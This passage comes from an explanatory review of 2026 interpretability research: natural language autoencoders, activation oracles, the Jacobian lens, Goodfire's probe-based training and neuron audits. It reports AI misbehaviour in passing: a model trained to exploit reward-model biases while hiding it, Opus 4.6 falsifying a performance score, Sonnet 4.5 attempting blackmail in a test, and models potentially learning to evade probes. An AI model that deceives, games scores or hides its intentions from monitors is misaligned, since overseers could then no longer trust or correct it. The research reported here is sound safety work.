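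The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it was in a test. In ordinary programming sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.

These percentages do not measure how often the model believed it was in a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, if its errors were independent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote about being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even explanations at tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test.

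The researchers couldn't check directly what the model believed, so they tested whether the rate moved in the expected direction. They had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. It also rose when they steered the model towards suspecting a test and fell when they steered it away. This evidence supports comparing one test with another, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method, but not a claim such as "the model knew it was being tested 20% of the time".

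### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test an auditor more fairly on a model whose secret they planted themselves, because they can check the auditor's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from earlier Anthropic research. Its training included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher grades to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

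An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded only if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched theirs on 22 reports.

The agents' success depended on what else they could use:

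| What the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably done | No reliable gain |
| Only the data from the first stage, including the invented documents | No gain, because searching the documents worked well by itself | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | Won more often | No reliable gain |

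Agents did better with only the first stage of the training data than with all of it. When they had all the data, they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations describing this as a known reward model bias. Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the altered Haiku, so they contained some information from the invented documents even though the NLA's own training text did not include them. Auditors of a real model could use the same advantage.

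The benchmark consists of one model with one secret, though, and the choice of layer mattered a lot. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward model bias that connected them. The researchers had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it will have helped the NLA more than it helped a search of the training data. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

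### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles also turn activations into text, but they answer a researcher's questions instead of writing a free-form description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (December 2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers, and to do tasks such as predicting the text before or after an activation. In one demonstration, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. From that model's activations, the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

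An oracle is useful to someone who knows what to ask, but nobody auditing Opus 4.6 would have thought to ask whether it mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian. The question also gives the oracle hints it can use to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

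According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could. Tests with hidden words can rule this out. In the experiments in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the secret word never appeared in the nearby text, and all four oracles still scored above the one-in-20 rate expected from guessing. The same paper cites a finding by Jakkli and colleagues that half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

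In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported the most informative test of all these tools, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In its main example, Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that the call randomNum(10, 2) in a short program returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

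The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it altered how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. Opus 4.8 was given either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

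None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. The four researchers had reason to hope for a better result, since Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three had worked on NLAs.

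The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among claims about edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases had an explanation that explicitly linked the two as cause and effect.

This suggests that success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, though it doesn't invalidate the result on the altered Haiku, where naming a hidden concept was most of the task. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, also gives little reason to prefer tools that read activations. The best tools overall relied only on prompting the model and examining its answers. The output of SAEs and activation oracles was too long and noisy for agents to use until the researchers had filtered it in several stages.

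### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, does not train a second model to interpret the first. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say the word, either immediately or later. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, so a long word may be out of reach.)

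A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a function's output changes when somebody slightly changes each number in its input. For layer k, the researchers computed

J_k = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_k(t),

where h_k(t) is the residual stream at layer k and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. They averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_k, rescale the result and apply the model's last table, which gives every word a score. The output is a ranked list.

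The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction would raise the score of "spider" by 4 units in one prompt, 2 in another and 0 in a third. The average effect is 2. If the effects were 4, −4 and 0, the average would be 0, and that direction would not put "spider" on the list. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last table directly to the middle layers, as if every layer represented words in the same way. It works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers.

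Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, the swap turns

h = 3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + the rest

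into

h = 0.5 × spider + 3 × ant + the rest.

After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues used the name J-space for the part of an activation that they could build by adding together a few of these word directions, usually at most 25. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations but had a disproportionate effect on the model's reasoning. In one experiment, they found the direction for a hidden middle step without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also stopped the change from spreading back into the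 J-space.

Other tasks hardly used the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and different tasks depend on different representations.

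The lens has also produced leads in audits. When Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score instead of improving the system, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it wrote the numbers. In the blackmail test, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts by Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, finds this last result less reliable because removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is fake, and what it writes affects what it does next.

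Nanda still found the main claim convincing. With two junior researchers, he reproduced parts of the study on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the three made errors or because the model is weaker. Questions with a hidden middle step gave an ambiguous result, because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. The attempt took few resources, though. They used 25 prompts to compute the lens, and Anthropic's tests suggest that ten would have worked nearly as well.

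The two methods now available to auditors have opposite weaknesses. The lens is a fixed calculation, so its output can't contain an invented explanation, but that output is a list of single words, and the reader has to supply the explanation. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and no one can make sense of some lists. An NLA can produce a full sentence, such as "the user is a native Russian speaker", but the sentence may be false.

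### A hidden space for thinking

Most of the public attention went to the J-space. MIT Technology Review published *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026). Axios wrote in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that Claude "uses a separate area to plan strategies".

In "J-space", "space" is a mathematical term for the set of all vectors that one can build from a few word directions. The J-space is not a separate area of the model, because it uses the same numbers as everything else the model represents, and the word directions may together span the entire residual stream. The experiments do support a difference in function, since some computations depend on the word directions much more than others do.

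Anthropic's account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explained the experiments clearly but used the cleanest examples. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, and the post concluded that all four answers drew on one shared representation. Across all such tests, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. The post also said that without its J-space, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In that experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token. Accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero, but the model did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its working.

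The name "global workspace", which comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, added to the excitement. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, see several close similarities to the human brain. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". Anthropic stated that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, and the evidence on hidden middle steps doesn't depend on whether it can.

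### How much of a thought the tools can read

Anthropic's public introduction to NLAs, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, described them as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike SAEs and attribution graphs. The technology site The Decoder wrote that NLAs make activations "readable as plain text". By July, *J-Space* (2026) sounded weary of such announcements: "Anthropic has managed to monitor Claude's internal thoughts. Again?"

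NLA explanations are "readable" only in the sense that they are in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for their themes, checking whether claims recur, and confirming anything important with another method. Readers are more likely to take a fluent paragraph that begins "the model suspects" at face value than an SAE feature, which looks as if it needs interpretation.

On the scale from the first section, an NLA explanation or a list of words from the lens supports the first claim, that a property can be read from the activations. NLA explanations are weaker evidence for it because they include fabricated details. Editing explanations and swapping words support the second claim, that the property has a causal influence. The spider experiment goes a little further and identifies an intermediate step, but it doesn't show which heads and MLPs produced the representation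 of "spider" or retrieved the number of legs. Nanda makes the same distinction in saying that the lens finds a model's variables rather than its algorithms. Barez and colleagues likewise discuss both kinds of tool in a chapter on representations, separately from circuits.

As with attribution graphs, failing to find something with these tools is weak evidence that it is absent. An NLA's description might omit a model's suspicion, a plan might not match any single word the lens can show, and a well-learned bad behaviour might not use the J-space at all. Future models could also become harder to interpret. The tools can still be useful for generating hypotheses, and Anthropic now uses such tools in some of its production monitors, as a later section describes.

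Gurnee and colleagues also point out that even when every word in a list is correct, the list doesn't show how the model relates the words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs, or from one that has just read about eight spiders with injured legs.

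## Goodfire's Silico and the promise of control during training

The methods in the previous sections examine or alter models that are already trained. Goodfire, which repeated Anthropic's circuit tracing on GPT-2 small, wants to use the same kind of evidence during training to influence what a model learns. At the end of April 2026, it released Silico, a platform for doing this. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, said in MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* that the company wanted to turn training into precision engineering by "exposing the knobs and dials so that you can actually use them".

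### What Silico does

Silico lets developers pick out single neurons or groups of neurons, see which inputs activate them, and trace their connections to earlier and later neurons. AI agents do much of this work. Goodfire calls its agent a "model neuroscientist" and offers a "health check" for problems such as undertraining. Customers need a model's weights, so they can use Silico on their own models or on open ones, but not on ChatGPT or Gemini. They have to request access to Silico, and Goodfire sets the price case by case.

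In one example Goodfire gave the magazine, its researchers asked a model whether a company should disclose that its AI behaved deceptively in 0.3% of cases, affecting 200 million users. Its answer was no, because disclosure would hurt the business. When the researchers boosted neurons associated with transparency and disclosure, the answer changed to yes nine times out of ten. Ho concluded that the model "already had the ethical reasoning circuitry" and that commercial considerations had outweighed it. The experiment shows that these neurons can influence the answer, but it doesn't identify a circuit, and testing a single question can't show what else the boost changed.

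This also steers a finished model, as with Golden Gate Claude, but Silico adjusts the weights attached to a neuron instead of the activations. Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told MIT Technology Review that Silico looked useful but that Goodfire was really "adding precision to the alchemy". He said that calling it engineering "makes it sound more principled than it is".

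### Finding the training data responsible

The simplest way to use internal evidence in training is to choose the training data with it. Developers often finish a chatbot's training with preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The model may also learn other traits that tend to distinguish the better responses, such as length or flattery.

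In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* described a way to find such lessons before training. The company runs the pairs through a model whose features it has already interpreted and checks which concepts the data would strengthen or weaken. It tested the method mostly on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs used for the open Olmo models. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variance in what the trained models learned.

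Training on Dolci also made models more likely to comply with dangerous requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced this to pairs of responses in which the better-rated one had complied with such a request. Training on a corrected version of the data improved general ability by a similar amount without the loss of safety. Goodfire also used the method to find a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Models trained on the data had learned to write these stories enthusiastically, a behavior developers would be unlikely to test for.

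Goodfire couldn't always fix the problems it found. After training, models produced many more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and the corrections only partly reduced this. The corrections also didn't fully stop models from praising users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. In a test with a known answer, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training responses, which made a model mention goblins about half the time. The method found the added data and removed the effect.

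Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* used a probe to find the data behind a single harmful behaviour. Preference training had made OLMo 2 7B comply with certain requests that it used to refuse. Removing the examples flagged by the probe and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those examples, so that the refusal counted as better, reduced it by 78%. These are some of the company's most convincing results because the improvement is in the model itself and needs no extra software after training.

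### Keeping an unwanted direction out

Filtering removes whole examples, even when only part of an example is unwanted. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, considers a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A developer might want the maths without the pirate. McGrath first estimates how much the text would affect each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

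effect on feature i = average over tokens of f_i × (d_i · g),

where f_i is the feature's strength, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in the activations along which the training error changes fastest. In the example, features for pirate speech and for maths are both affected, along with others for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

One option is to remove the pirate direction from the gradient. If the gradient is g = (3, 4) and the pirate direction is (1, 0), training would use (0, 4) instead. According to McGrath, this eventually fails. Sounding like a pirate still lowers the loss on the training text, so the model learns another way to represent pirate speech.

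Preventative steering, one of the methods McGrath cites as an inspiration, avoids this by removing the model's need to learn the trait. Suppose that predicting the text well requires a pirate reading of 5 and the model's own reading is 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the developer adds 4 along the pirate direction during training, the weights no longer need to change for that purpose, and the reading should return to about 1 when the developer stops adding it. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead deletes the direction from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn the task without it.

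McGrath calls this approach "not fighting backprop", referring to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. The pirate text is only an illustration, and he says current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours.

### A probe as the source of reward

Goodfire's most detailed result uses probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking facts is slow and expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used activations from the 12-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, as a cheap substitute for a fact-checker.

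They first had Gemma answer questions that call for long, factual replies, on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair its false claims. The researchers trained four probes to imitate these judgments, and then used the probes as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question, and one probe marks the words that make a checkable claim.
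2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this is high enough, the claim goes on to the next step.
3. In a separate conversation, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable response.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. One of two further probes, for retractions or for corrections, uses the copy's activations to estimate whether the response has dealt with the error.
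5. The original Gemma also grades the response for legibility and relevance, and the reward is the product of the three scores.
6. Training adjusts the weights of the model that is learning, so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

For example, if legibility is 0.9, relevance is 1 and the probe's score is 0.8, the reward is 0.72. Because the scores are multiplied, a high probe score can't make up for an illegible response. The researchers also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because admitting an error is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise have learned only to retract.

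Training ran for 360 steps. Over the first 300, computing the rewards cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. That figure includes the probes, which keep running after training, and the best of 32 attempted repairs for each flagged claim. The researchers divide it into three parts:

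| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Repairs inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs fix or retract the false claims themselves | 13 |

If the original model made 100 false claims, the whole system would leave about 42, and the trained model without the probes would still make about 90. The same monitoring and inserted repairs reduced false claims by roughly 31% in an untrained Gemma, more than half of the total reduction. So most of the improvement comes from checking the model's output as it writes, and training changes the model's own behavior only modestly.

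The probes detected 56% of the trained model's false claims, and about 15% of their warnings were wrong. Gemini judged that the model corrected 22% of the detected false claims and properly retracted 36%, so it did neither for the other 42%. In rare cases, repeated repairs caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

The effect on other abilities seems small. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was two percentage points, from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The model also made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before), so it had not simply become vaguer. However, Goodfire's set-up could have missed a loss of mathematical ability, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3% in it on a mathematics test where Google had reported 83.8%.

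Gemini both labeled the data for training the probes and graded the final test, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest independent work is *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which also trains against hallucinations with a reward based on internal signals. The signals come from attention heads, in a system where several AI agents answer questions using retrieved documents. The results support the general idea but do not confirm Goodfire's figures. Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, published an approving account of the work on training data in September 2026, but it describes Goodfire's own experiments, not a replication.

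### Changing the signal instead of the behaviour

Many safety researchers think that developers should never train against interpretability tools. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post about the company's plans, calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects something bad, the model may learn to do the same thing in a way the probe can't detect, and the developer would then get no warning from the probe.

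The direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the first section shows how this could happen. If d stood for "this claim is false" instead of "this text is in French", training could lower the reading by making the model state fewer falsehoods. It could also move the information into the third entry of the vector, which doesn't affect the reading, so the reading would fall to zero while the model's output stayed exactly the same.

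McGrath agrees that naive versions of the method fail in this way. Goodfire's main safeguard is the frozen copy in step 4. The model being trained can change the copy's activations only by writing different text, so rearranging its own activations doesn't increase its reward. Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". It cites as evidence that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though that comparison used a single training run.

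Even with this safeguard, the model could learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy treats as true. Gemini, checking claims with web searches, found fewer false ones, which suggests that this was not the main effect. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might start to evade the probes with more training, and say that this needs further work.

It is also unclear whether the safeguard would help with deception. The frozen copy processes the text, which contains any hallucinations, but it has no access to the activations of the model being trained, and a hidden intention may exist only there. Reading those activations directly would bring back the original problem.

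A related worry is that developers will need some interpretability tools to check the finished model independently, but using those tools during training could make them unreliable. McGrath suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and keeping slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the final test. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and notes that tools based on the same assumptions may fail together. In the August 2026 test described in the previous section, activation oracles did not improve predictions of ordinary behaviour, so they would not yet make a strong final check.

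### Better gauges than knobs

Ho's phrase is most accurate if "dial" means a gauge that developers read. Goodfire's analysis of preference data showed developers in advance what training would teach, including things they had not thought to look for. The test with planted goblins confirmed that the analysis could find a real cause.

The evidence for knobs is weaker. Developers can push some behaviours in a chosen direction during training, and the side effects measured so far are small. But the "control" for hallucinations consists of four probes, a second copy of the model, thousands of questions graded by Gemini and a training run, and it changes the model's own rate of false claims by a tenth. The invented links and the flattery about physics show that a developer can sometimes identify a property precisely but not remove it completely. Developers also don't need to know the circuit behind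 a behaviour to use these methods, since a probe can provide a useful reward even if nobody knows how the model came to represent a claim as false.

### Investors and OpenAI

Goodfire has grown quickly on the promise of this work. It raised a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, then announced another $50 million in funding in April 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it raised a further $150 million in early 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, and at the same time presented intentional design as a new part of its research. Its backers include Anthropic.

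In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for about four times that valuation. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

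OpenAI and Goodfire are working together anyway. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers are to use their platform to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work could still provide the first public evidence of how these methods perform on a leading company's training runs.

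The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The next section discusses Cammarata's essay on neurons.

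## The claim that most neurons are already understandable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neural networks are much less tangled than most of the field believes. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed too muddled to study. Cammarata thinks most neurons make sense as they are, so researchers can examine them directly instead of training a second network to stand in for them. He is partly withdrawing his own evidence, since he co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In 2023 he also started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

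### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the case against neurons being understandable came from one vision model, InceptionV1. It contained the car-and-cat neuron, and researchers could interpret almost nothing in its last layer. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the model where a car detector seemed to feed a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This circuit led to the idea of superposition, which is that networks store extra features in overlapping directions.

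If that is right, a network puts unrelated things in the same neuron simply because they rarely interfere. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns very little from knowing which things share a neuron.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to understand. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in OpenAI's project.

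### A V shape and a car facing forwards

Cammarata now thinks that the car-and-cat neuron detects a sharp V that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, lists other things that activate the neuron, including fox faces and rising flames or jets of water. Round shapes suppress it. *Zoom In* had specifically ruled out a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, so if Cammarata is right, the original check failed.

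Cammarata blames the tools used to study neurons. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers had a program generate the image that activated it most strongly. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, explains that the training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and he also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

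The same article says that the supposed dog neurons in the other example detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Both a dog's face and a car seen from the front fit that description, and the signal goes on to circuits for both. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposed to be hidden. He says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

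This is awkward for such an influential theory, but the case for superposition never depended on these two examples alone. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 stored five features in two dimensions, and the mistake about dogs doesn't affect that result. Whether large networks do the same was always an open question.

### Retraining the old model

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that the original layer was hard to read because the old design learned badly in its deeper layers. Newer designs fixed that for reasons unrelated to interpretability. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds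 of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular cars.

He went further with one of the earlier layers, cutting it from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the model. According to 雷峰网, a single neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others handled round shapes. Superposition might have led one to expect ten neurons with jumbled meanings instead.

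This test is weaker than it looks because superposition depends on features being absent most of the time, and almost every photograph contains curves. The 2022 toy networks didn't overlap common features either. Squeezing a layer that detects rare things, such as particular dog breeds, would be a harder test.

### Growing like a branch

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then adds related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step between them was small. Cammarata and colleagues first described the idea in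 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

If a neuron's responses are related, rather than unrelated as in superposition, a researcher can make sense of them by following the connections, and can work on the network without first separating its features.

A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so a story about how a neuron developed is easy to make up afterwards. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron whose responses spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. Such a story becomes evidence if researchers check saved copies of the model from different points in training and find that the responses appeared in the predicted order, with "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says that this holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of the original InceptionV1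 design. Comparing these chains with invented ones between randomly chosen topics would show how often people find a path where none exists.

### Counting poles in Qwen3-32B

The figure reported in the news comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many of these also have minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

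A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the simple MLPs described at the start, ReLU removes negative values, so a neuron has only one pole. Neurons in models such as Qwen take two readings of the residual stream, pass one through a function similar to ReLU, and multiply the output by the other reading. If the output is 3, a second reading of 2 gives an activation of 6, and a second reading of −2 gives −6. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so an activation of −6 pushes the stream in the opposite direction from 6.

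The audit counts a neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron that responds to one subject when positive and to an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. Even if each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would be clean in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

The verdicts depend partly on an automated tool that evaluates the contexts in which a neuron is active, and partly on people rechecking the odd cases. For example, the tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that functions that seem unrelated almost always turn out to be related in this way. He may well be right, but rechecking only the neurons that seem to have unrelated functions can only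 increase the number counted as understandable. A fair audit would search just as hard for missed functions in the neurons that passed.

Much also depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks. Weak activations of the *Titanic* neuron bring in other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its highest activation is 10 and that a sample contains 10,000 tokens:

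| Activation | Tokens | What the text is about |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 20 | The *Titanic* |
| 2 to 5 | 80 | Other voyages and steamships |
| 0.5 to 2 | 400 | A loose mixture |

Someone who counts only activations above half the maximum finds one function, while someone who takes the top 1% of tokens (100 tokens) finds two related functions. The top 5% consists mostly of the loose mixture, so someone who uses that cutoff might classify the same neuron as not understood.

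Cammarata acknowledges this, and says the share also depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. When he looked only at strong activations in some small samples, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept a rough one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

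The essay compares the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but the difference can't measure progress because, as DeepTech深科技 points out, the models, tools and standards were all different. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 described each GPT-2 neuron and the researchers tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations, whereas the new audit counts the neurons' jobs.

The same report describes a test on 200 random neurons that is a closer comparison. AI agents used a written description of each neuron to compose new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. Among the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. This is a good result, and it is more informative than the 90% because a wrong description would have failed the test.

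### The companion paper and the replies

The idea already had some support. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, and the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This result gives a reason for ignoring weak activations, a choice the essay had mostly left to judgment.

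They also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains what the description mentions, such as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The paper concludes, more cautiously than the essay's title, that most neurons have one dominant role and some are "genuinely polysemantic".

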